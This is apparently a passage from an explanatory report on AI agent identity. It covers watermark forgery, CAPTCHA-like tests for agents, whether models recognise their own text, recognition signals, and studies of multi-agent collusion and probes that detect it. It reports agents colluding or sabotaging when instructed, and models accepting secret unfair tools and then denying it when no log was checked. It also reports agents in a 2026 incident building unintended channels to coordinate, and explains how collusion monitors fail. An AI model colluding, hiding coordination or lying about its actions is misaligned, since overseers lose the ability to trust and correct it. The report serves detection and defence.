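| Green list, creative writing | Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 86% |
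| SynthID, creative writing | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 84% |
| SynthID, creative writing | Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 89% |
| SynthID, book reports | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 13% |
| SynthID, book reports | Llama 3.2 3B | – | 6% |

In three of the four green-list tests, forged text passed more often than genuinely watermarked text. Against SynthID, the attack worked on creative writing but failed on book reports, where the detector flagged forged text about as often as unmarked text. An and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call the method's ability to imitate such patterns universal.

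The exact rates are also uncertain. A second table gives 76% instead of 93% for what appears to be the same creative-writing test. The researchers set the detector to allow 1% false alarms, but it flagged 6% to 15% of unmarked text from the attackers' own models. A detector in real use would need a stricter threshold, which would flag less forged text but also miss more genuine text.

A model can forge the watermark of a model from a different family. When Llama models imitated the watermarks of GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B, the detector accepted 43% to 55% of the forgeries. Work from 2024, cited in *TANGO* (2026), had already shown that a model can learn a watermark from another model's output. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62.0% success rate against one watermark after training on only 100 pairs of texts, again without access to the key or the detector. An earlier method trained on 10,000 examples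 succeeded 6.0% of the time.

An attacker can also start with a genuine watermarked text and change a few words. Removing "not" from "the manager has not approved this expense" reverses the meaning but hardly affects the count of green tokens. Developers want a watermark to survive light editing, but that robustness makes this forgery possible.

Researchers have proposed several defences, each with a cost:

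- *Make the mark depend on more of the preceding text.* *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* cites evidence that models learn such marks much less easily. But each edit then disturbs more of the mark, so it is easier to erase.
- *Look for signs of forgery.* According to *TANGO*, some statistical tests can flag marks that another model has learned. These tests address learned forgeries and would not necessarily catch a genuine text with a few words changed.
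- *Build a digital signature into the mark.* *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) takes this approach, so a detector's owner can check the mark but not forge it. An attacker can still copy a genuine passage and write something else around it. The design specifies how much of the passage must survive for the mark to verify.

An and colleagues call for cryptographic proof that ties a text to its model, though they did not develop a defence. For messages between agents, an ordinary signature over the whole message is simpler. Any edit invalidates the signature, which is a drawback for an essay but lets a payment tool reject altered messages, as it should.

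### Testing whether a model is taking part

Some online services welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can easily submit thousands of junk requests, so they care less about which model is visiting than whether there is one at all. A signed web request does not prove that an agent sent it, because a script can use an agent's key. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose a counterpart to the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to check for humans. Their version is meant to be easy for language models and hard for scripts.

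The service chooses a set of facts at random, writes them into a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and asks the client a question about it. The service can compute the answer from the facts, but the client has to work it out from the report. On 100 of these challenges, eight language models scored between 85% and 100%, and 96.5% overall. Two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

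A 21% success rate is too high if the script can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the script has a 90% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut its chance to about 1%, but a model with the average score would then pass only 90% of the time and the weakest model only 61%. The scripts were also simple. An attacker who studied enough challenges could work out the templates and write a better script, so Xu and Li recommend replacing the templates regularly.

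A correct answer is evidence that a model helped produce it, but a malicious agent can pass as easily as an honest one. An operator can also use a model for the challenge and a script for everything after it. If one pass allows a thousand submissions, the challenge uses fewer than two tokens per submission. Xu and Li acknowledge both problems and present the test as a way to make abuse more expensive. Their proposed scoring system is less consistent, because it gives full marks to any client with a verified declaration that it is an agent, although they point out that a script can use such an identity.

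They also tested whether a shopping website could recognise agents from their behaviour, without setting a challenge. They recorded 720 visits by 12 people, several kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Some of the bots used agent software to pose as agents. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they had not seen. The best made no mistakes in 600 test visits, but another mistook 47 of 360 bot visits for agent visits. The same kinds of bot appeared in both training and testing, so the results do not show how well the classifiers would recognise a new kind of bot.

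### How many accepted agents are impostors

How far a company can trust an accepted agent depends on both the check's error rate and how many impostors try. Suppose a fingerprint check accepts 99% of genuine agents and 1% of impostors, and 100,000 agents connect.

| Impostors among those connecting | Impostors accepted | Genuine agents accepted | Impostors among those accepted | Genuine agents among those rejected |
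|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 98,901 | 0.001% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 98,010 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 49,500 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% | 0.01% |

If a fraction *p* of those connecting are impostors, and the check accepts a fraction *a* of impostors and a fraction *b* of genuine agents, then impostors make up *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) of those accepted.

When impostors are rare, almost every accepted agent is genuine, even if the check is mediocre, but most rejected agents can also be genuine. In the first row, the check rejects 999 genuine agents and 99 impostors, so about nine in ten alarms are false. Staff who investigate these alarms may soon start accepting flagged agents without investigating them.

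When genuine agents are rare, most of the visitors a classifier accepts as agents can be scripts. Suppose only one in 100 visitors to a website is an agent and the rest are scripts. The classifier that mistook 47 of 360 bot visits for agents also recognised every real agent. At those rates, it would accept all 100 agents and about 1,290 scripts out of 10,000 visitors, so 93% of the visitors it accepted would be scripts.

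These calculations also assume that impostors do not adapt. Disguising Gemma raised its pass rate on LLMmap from 12% to 95%, so an error rate measured on undisguised models can greatly understate how often a deliberate imitator would pass. If the impostors in the first row passed 95% of the time, 95 would get in instead of one. They would still be only about 0.1% of accepted agents, but if each stole one $100 payment, the company's loss would rise from $100 to $9,500.

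### Whether models recognise their own writing

An agent that can recognise text from its own model could identify copies of itself without exchanging keys. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models for this ability to recognise their own text, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged the texts of all ten.

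In one task, the researchers asked each model whether it had written a given text. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would score 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. In the other task, each model chose the author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the same as guessing.

Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a long text, and five did so for short texts. The models attributed 97.7% of the long texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. The ten models' written reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5 once ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that it had not been released yet.

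*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a dispute over whether models can recognise their own text. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to distinguish their own text from that of people and other models, and that further training made them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability the same year, because the models they tested picked the answer that seemed best.

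The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. *Know Thyself?* asked models to pick themselves out from nine other capable models, and to name the author, a model also had to identify itself by the correct name. *AwarenessBench* (2026) shows a model one text by a person and one by the model itself, so guessing scores 50%. A model can do well here by recognising AI writing in general.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models use a text's quality to judge whether they wrote it. A strong model that claims every well-written text as its own will appear to recognise its own writing when the other texts are weak, but will fail when they are equally good. This may reconcile several of the conflicting results.

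The most positive recent result shows the same difficulty. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could recognise its own one-sentence news summaries. The model labelled as its own 85% to 88% of the summaries it had written and almost none of those written by people. But it was about as likely to label as its own summaries from its base version, the model before training as an assistant. It also recognised 89% of the summaries it had written in the role of a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. The model was recognising the usual style of an AI assistant, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a message came from a copy of itself.

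A model may also contain information about who wrote a text that its answers do not reveal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models trained as assistants are less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), 13 of 25 open-weight models had a distinct internal pattern for their own earlier messages in a conversation. A program with access to a model's internals might use such signals. However, the pattern for earlier messages may reflect their place in the conversation, which would not help a model recognise a message that a copy of it wrote in another conversation.

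### Being told that a partner is a copy

Recognising a copy is different from treating it as oneself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models that an identical deployment was running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Versions taught "I am my weights" said yes in 70% of answers, those taught "I am my goal" in 80%, and those taught "I am this running process" in none. The other deployment was the same in each case, so the models' answers depended on how training had defined "I".

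The claim that a partner is a copy can also change how a model behaves, even if the claim is false. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive ten points each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes *C* points to a total of *T* therefore ends the round with

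(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2.

Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so keeping everything is best for that player whatever the other does. But if both keep everything, they end the round with 10 points each, and if both contribute everything, they end with 16 each.

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In some games they told each model that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told it that it was playing itself. They also instructed each model to favour the common good, instructed it to favour itself, or gave it neither instruction. The false claim changed average contributions by up to about four points per round.

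When both players had instructions to favour the common good, all four models contributed less if they believed they were playing themselves. GPT-4o, for example, gave 2.3 points less per round. When both had instructions to be selfish, all four contributed more if they believed this, and GPT-4o gave 3.0 points more.

The effect was much smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped reminding the models each round who they were playing. The largest average change was then 1.3 points, and several differences were not statistically significant. The repeated reminders may have influenced the first experiment, since Claude sometimes remarked on them and in one game kept count of them up to seven.

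In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. When instructed to favour the common good, Claude contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew the others were copies, the opposite of its response in the first experiment. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Across the three experiments, only some combinations of model and instructions produced a reliable difference, so the results do not support a general tendency to favour copies.

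Long and Teplica also never told a model that it was playing a different named model, such as telling GPT-4o that its partner was Claude, so it is unclear whether the models reacted to their own name or to any specific name. Either way, a sentence in the instructions was enough to change how they played, and an impostor can write such a sentence without imitating the model's style.

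## Shared conventions and collusion

People often identify fellow members of a group by a recognition signal, which is a word, action or habit such as a password, an accent or a handshake. Outsiders can often copy these signals. Biologists and economists have long studied when such a signal can hold a group together and when imitators will ruin it.

### The handshake and the mimic

The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, a player earns:

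| | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Defecting | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays better against either choice. In a population of defectors everyone earns 1, and a lone cooperator earns 0 and dies out.

The economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) how a small group can escape mutual defection with a "secret handshake". The newcomers give a signal that nobody has used before, cooperate with anyone who gives it back, and defect against everyone else. If they make up a share *h* of the population and meet partners at random, each newcomer earns 3*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h* on average, while the defectors still earn 1. The newcomers do better however rare they are, so they spread.

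A mimic can exploit their success by giving the signal and then defecting. Suppose the population now contains genuine members, mimics and plain defectors in shares *h*, *m* and *d*.

| Type | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Genuine member | 3*h* + *d* |
| Mimic | 5*h* + *m* + *d* |
| Plain defector | *h* + *m* + *d* = 1 |

The mimic beats the genuine member by 2*h* + *m*, which is always positive. Genuine members still beat plain defectors while 2*h* is greater than *m*, but once mimics outnumber them by more than two to one, giving the signal honestly is worse than ignoring it. Everyone's payoff eventually returns to 1, and the signal no longer carries any information.

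The handshake is safer when a mimic has nothing to gain. If two agents only need to agree on a file format, an agent that gives the signal and then picks the wrong format hurts itself as well as its partner. Robson found that the handshake could produce lasting gains in such games, but only temporary ones in the prisoner's dilemma.

A signal that takes points from whoever gives it deters mimicry only if it takes more from the mimic than from the member. If a member loses *c* points by giving the signal and a mimic loses *k*, then in a group of genuine members the mimic earns 5 − *k* and each member earns 3 − *c*. Mimicry fails when *k* − *c* is greater than 2. A signal that takes 10 points from everyone gives no protection, because the deductions cancel, and it also leaves members worse off than defectors. A favourite phrase gives no protection either, because a mimic can use it as easily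 as a member can. A digital signature works because the holder of the private key can produce it with almost no effort and nobody else can feasibly produce it.

Repeated meetings can also help deter mimics. If members stop cooperating with a partner after its first defection, a mimic earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, or *n* + 4 over *n* rounds. Two members who cooperate with each other earn 3*n* each, which is more from the third round onwards. But a mimic that can come back under a new name avoids this penalty, and Sybil attacks exploit the same weakness in reputation systems.

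### Green beards and tags

Biologists call the handshake the green-beard effect. William Hamilton described the idea in 1964, and Richard Dawkins named it in 1976, imagining a gene that gives its bearers a green beard and also makes them help anyone else who has one. The same gene has to produce the beard and make its bearers both recognise it in others and help them. If three separate genes had these effects, a mutant could have the beard without helping others.

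Real green beards are rare, but in 2003 Queller and colleagues reported one in a slime mould whose cells gather when food runs out. A gene called *csA* puts a sticky protein on the surface of each cell, where it binds to the same protein on other cells and pulls them into the group. The protein serves as the sign, the means of recognising it and the help. It would be hard for a cell to display the protein without also sticking to its neighbours, so the sign is hard to fake regardless of how much energy it takes to produce.

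Most signals are easier to separate from the behaviour they are meant to indicate. *Evolution of Cooperation without Reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) seemed to show that this need not matter. In its computer model, each of 100 agents had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helped a partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowered the agent's own score by 0.1 and raised the partner's by 1. More successful agents left more copies, with occasional random changes. When agents had three chances to help per generation, they helped 73.6% of the time, although they had no memory of past encounters.

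Roberts and Sherratt (2002) replied that the model had ruled out mimics, agents that share a tag but do not help. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always helped each other, whether or not they benefited. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse partners with the same tag, cooperation collapsed. Edmonds and Hales rebuilt the model independently in 2003 and also traced its cooperation to the rule that agents with identical tags must help each other.

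In Jansen and van Baalen's (2006) model, tags could still support cooperation when agents interacted mainly with neighbours and many tags circulated at once. Mimics eventually overran each group, but by then cooperators with a different tag were increasing elsewhere. Cooperation therefore survived in the population even though no single tag stayed trustworthy.

### Sixty entries on one team

The best-known use of a recognition signal between programs came in 2004, at a tournament Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised to mark twenty years since Robert Axelrod's contests. In Axelrod's contests, programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

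A team from the University of Southampton, led by Nicholas Jennings, submitted 60 of the 223 entries. Wired reported at the time that these programs opened with a prearranged series of five to ten moves. If the opponent answered correctly, one program, the master, defected every time, while the other sacrificed its own score by cooperating every time. Against other teams' programs, the Southampton programs defected to hold down the opponent's score. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

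The sacrifice lowered the team's total score. Two teammates who cooperated would earn 6 points between them in each round, but a master and its servant earned only 5. The plan made sense because the organisers ranked programs individually, so one very high score was worth more than sixty decent ones. If all 59 teammates had served a single master, it would have earned 5 points per round instead of 3 against 59 of its 222 opponents. This would have raised its average by about half a point per round, which is a large margin between good strategies.

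Not everyone considered the win fair. The rules allowed several entries from one team, and Slany and Kienreich, two other entrants, note that the call for participation explicitly permitted strategies that worked together. Jennings told Wired that the group wanted to test ideas about teamwork among software agents. Critics objected that the opening moves were a form of communication, which the prisoner's dilemma is supposed to exclude, and that the ranking did not account for the programs sacrificed to produce it. Slany and Kienreich had entered teams too, but they pointed out that their improved version of Tit for Tat came first or second among the individual strategies.

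Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The result shows that a ranking of individuals can reward a coalition, and that one operator with many entries can exploit this. It is only weak evidence about which strategy is best for a program on its own. The organisers' 2005 event included a contest limited to one entry per person, which Jiawei Li won with an adaptive strategy.

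The tournament's format also helped protect Southampton's signal from forgery. An outsider who knew the opening moves could have collected the servants' points, but entrants submitted their programs in advance and could not study earlier matches. Agents that exchange messages on a shared channel for months do not have that protection.

### Colluders, thieves and auditors

Two of the three agents that review a company's expenses might come to treat some habit as a sign that the other will approve a claim without reading the receipt. Their recognition signal would then support collusion, meaning coordination for an aim the company has not authorized. The rule that two of three reviewers must sign would still appear to work, but the second signature would no longer add a check on the claim.

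The same habit makes the colluders vulnerable. A thief who notices it can imitate it to get a false $100 claim approved, just as a mimic collects 5 points from a trusting member. An auditor can also imitate it in a test claim to see which reviewers respond. The group cannot tell the thief, the auditor and a genuine member apart unless it finds a better signal.

An honest reviewer may have the colluders' habit by chance. The colluders will then wrongly count on that reviewer, and an investigator may wrongly accuse it. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that agents looking for a partner took it as a sign of partnership when another agent echoed their wording.

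Agents in one company need common formats and routines to work together, so whether a shared convention is collusive depends on how they use it. Researchers define collusion differently. One common definition, from Foxabbott and colleagues in 2023, counts a group as colluding if its members gain at a victim's expense. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that a language model may have no stable interests of its own to advance. They instead require that the agents communicate, at least indirectly, and then take actions that the system's operator considers harmful. Neither definition requires intent, so an experiment can count carelessness as collusion.

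### Collusion with and without an instruction

The interpretation of a collusion experiment depends heavily on whether anyone told the agents to collude. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions. The researchers gave teams of agents a joint task, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and opened a private channel between two of the agents. They told some pairs only to serve the team and others to maximise their own combined reward. They compared both with teams that had only a public channel.

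They looked for collusion in actions and in words. For actions, they calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. For words, another model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models moved in the collusive direction after the private channel opened.

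| Change from the public-channel teams | No instruction to collude | Instructed to collude |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The rating of its messages rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first column is too weak to support Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude without being asked. If a private channel made no difference and scores varied only by chance, each model would have about an even chance of showing a rise, and 11 or more of 19 would do so about one time in three. Fifteen or more would do so only about one time in a hundred, so the effect of the instruction is much more convincing.

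A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, which could improve their results even without collusion. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of this extra communication. In their example of a pair not instructed to collude, the exchange looks like ordinary cooperation: one agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work.

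Agents that did plan to collude often failed to carry it out, a pattern the researchers call "collusion on paper". The harm they could do also depended on their roles. In the hospital task, overall loss on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.04 and 0.09 when the agents behaved normally. Pairs told to sabotage the hospital raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30 if one of them controlled the shared resources. Sabotaging pairs made up of ordinary departments raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, but only to 0.07 with Kimi-K2. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

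Other evidence of spontaneous collusion is scattered. Rose and colleagues ran a task in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers counted at least one agent's behaviour as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Agents stated reasoning about colluding in only two of those rounds, and the researchers say the rest may reflect poor judgement. An agent that approves work it cannot check because of poor judgement is still a problem for its operator, but a different one from collusion.

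The most serious case happened outside a planned collusion study. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Rose and colleagues, citing an investigation by the evaluator METR, report that the agents built channels to each other that their designers had not intended and coordinated through them. One incident is not enough to tell how common this is, but it shows that agents can collude without an experimenter telling them to.

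Some collusion needs no recognition signal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no channel for communicating. Each program could see its competitors' prices and could learn that undercutting them was unprofitable. These programs were not language models, but an agent that sets prices could learn this too.

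### Collusion as an offer

An agent can also be offered a chance to collude, rather than being instructed to or devising the plan itself. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studied this in two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game in which players harvested apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The experimenters offered an agent either a private channel or a set of strategic hints to share with one partner of its choice. They stated explicitly that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted.

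Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The researchers then reworded the offer neutrally, keeping the exclusive access but removing the statement that it was unfair. The two models that had refused then accepted in many cases, and four newer models showed a similar pattern.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
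|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The neutral columns are limited evidence. In a game about bluffing, a private channel offered by the game's designer can look like part of the rules, and the neutral wording removed the clearest reason to refuse it. Still, the two models that originally refused were not accepting everything, since they took harmless tools described in the same neutral style only 0% to 37% of the time. The results suggest that these models respond strongly to the word "unfair" but much less reliably to unfairness that isn't labeled.

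The acceptances under the original wording are harder to excuse, because the offer stated the problem. When the researchers removed the goal of maximising points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, but three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time.

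The four small models that played full games did coordinate after agreeing to collude. In the card game, members of an alliance with a private channel challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Zeng and Rudzicz did not have the newer models play full games, so their results for those models show only whether they were willing to collude, not how well they could do it.

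### Reading collusion from a model's internal states

Colluding agents may say nothing incriminating in public, so researchers have looked inside the models. As a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to use those numbers to distinguish two kinds of situation.

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes can detect collusion. Its main part has 50 scenarios in which four agents debate a decision and vote. In half of the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push through the worse option. A probe gives each agent a score, and a formula turns the four scores into one for the group. One version subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

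*S* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 − (*s*₃ + *s*₄)/2

This works well if exactly two agents collude. Another version uses only the highest score. The researchers tried five methods, and none was best in every case. This fits their mathematical argument that no single test is likely to be best when the number of colluders and the strength of the signal are unknown.

They report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached 1.00 on the committee scenarios. When trained only on those scenarios, the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which two agents shared a hidden signal. On six other kinds of task, such as code review and news writing, the best method for Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm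 rate of 1%. The 38% figure is rough because that test had 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would exceed the 1% limit.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) point out in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that every colluder in this design, and no honest agent, had been instructed to collude. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark adds agents that receive the same instruction, along with a note that they have declined, and then refuse to take part.

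| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues: instructed colluders from honest groups | 1.00 |
| Rose and colleagues: uninstructed mutual approval from honest rounds, five methods | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| Mohsin and Rahman: colluders from refusers, with the published training method | 0.46 |
| Mohsin and Rahman: colluders from refusers, with refusers added to the training | 1.00 |
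| The same improved probe, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| A probe trained on agents' free choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The published method did no better than chance against refusers. Adding refusers to the training seemed to solve the problem, but the score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the note and ran the agents' messages through the model again. This suggests that the improved probe had mostly learned to detect the instruction and the note, though part of the drop may come from testing it on text unlike its training data. Three repeats, with other models or another task, gave 0.75 to 0.80, so the instruction explains most of the signal but not all of it.

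A rebuilt version of another published detector behaved the same way. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had private instructions to coordinate honestly. An operator who acted on those alarms would punish agents that had done the right thing along with the colluders.

Scoring a discussion after the vote creates a separate problem, because a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without access to the model. The same rule detected nothing before the vote, when a warning would still be useful.

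Activations seem to contain information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and left each one free to join the scheme or refuse. A probe trained on those choices could not use the instruction to distinguish them, and its AUROC was still 0.73 after the instruction was removed. The probe is still a weak alarm. Its best version caught 45% of attempts and raised false alarms in 1% of other discussions. If one discussion in a thousand involves collusion, 100,000 discussions would produce about 45 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

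The researchers also trained a collusive goal directly into a model, so there was no instruction for a probe to detect. The improved probe separated these agents from agents with comparable honest training almost perfectly (0.995), but at its original alarm threshold it also flagged 21% of the honest groups. This test used only ten scenarios, and the probe may have picked up some other trace of the training.

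A detector that reads instructions could still reveal that someone has hijacked an agent through a document, in a system where the operator cannot see everything the agent reads. But it should not be used to decide whether an agent is guilty. It also offers little help with spontaneous collusion. Rose and colleagues got mixed results there, and Mohsin and Rahman found their probe no better than chance on episodes from earlier research. The agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly, and a simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89.

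### Does authenticated identity help or hinder collusion?

Authentication makes colluders easier to hold responsible, but it also makes them easier to find for each other. A rough calculation shows which effect wins. Suppose an agent's operator gains *g* from collusion if the agent finds a partner, which happens with probability *p*. Someone notices the collusion with probability *q* and can trace it to the operator with probability *a*, in which case the operator pays a penalty *F*. The expected gain is

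*p*(*g* − *qaF*).

Authenticated identity raises both *p* and *a*. Suppose collusion gains $100 and the penalty is $1,000. If investigators notice one case in five, perfect tracing makes the expected penalty $200, so collusion is unprofitable. If they notice one case in twenty, the expected penalty is at most $50. Collusion is then profitable even with perfect tracing, and better identification mainly helps partners meet.

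None of the experiments above compared collusion with and without authentication, so the evidence on how authentication affects the choice of partner is indirect. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the secret hints in the study by Zeng and Rudzicz, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97% and 95% of the time. Claude always refused, so almost none of these alliances formed. The researchers had shuffled the list of partners, so the models were choosing by label, not position. A reliable record of who had accepted before would have led them to a more willing partner.

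Verifying identity also protects colluding agents from mimics. If their signal is easy to copy, any apparent partner might be a thief or an auditor, and that doubt limits the risks they will take. A signature confirms who the partner is, but not whether it is loyal. Signatures also leave evidence, so colluders have a reason to avoid them.

Openness between competitors can make collusion easier, as one case from a human market suggests. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual concrete firms charged, hoping that customers would shop around, but it did not improve enforcement. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, most likely because each firm could now see whether its rivals were undercutting it.

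However, accountability is impossible without some lasting identity, and Reid and colleagues point out that reputation depends on it too. They also note that the company running a colluding agent usually profits from the collusion, so it has little reason to investigate. They therefore recommend that marketplaces require monitoring from everyone and watch for patterns across all participants, such as prices that move together. In the calculation, these measures raise *q*, and a higher *a* achieves little without *q*.

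Investigators also need records that the agent does not control. Zeng and Rudzicz asked some of the newer models that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. When the observer had only the model's answer to rely on, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the log.

These two effects of identity can be separated by showing different information to different parties. The US Federal Communications Commission has verified bidders' identities in many radio spectrum auctions while hiding from them who placed which bid. A company could treat its expense reviewers the same way. Each reviewer would sign with its own key, and the payment tool and the auditors would check the signatures. Until the decision was final, a reviewer would not learn who else was assigned to a claim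 or how they had voted. This would not suit the planner and the finance agent, which have to know each other to do their jobs, so the payment tool should still look up the approval itself.
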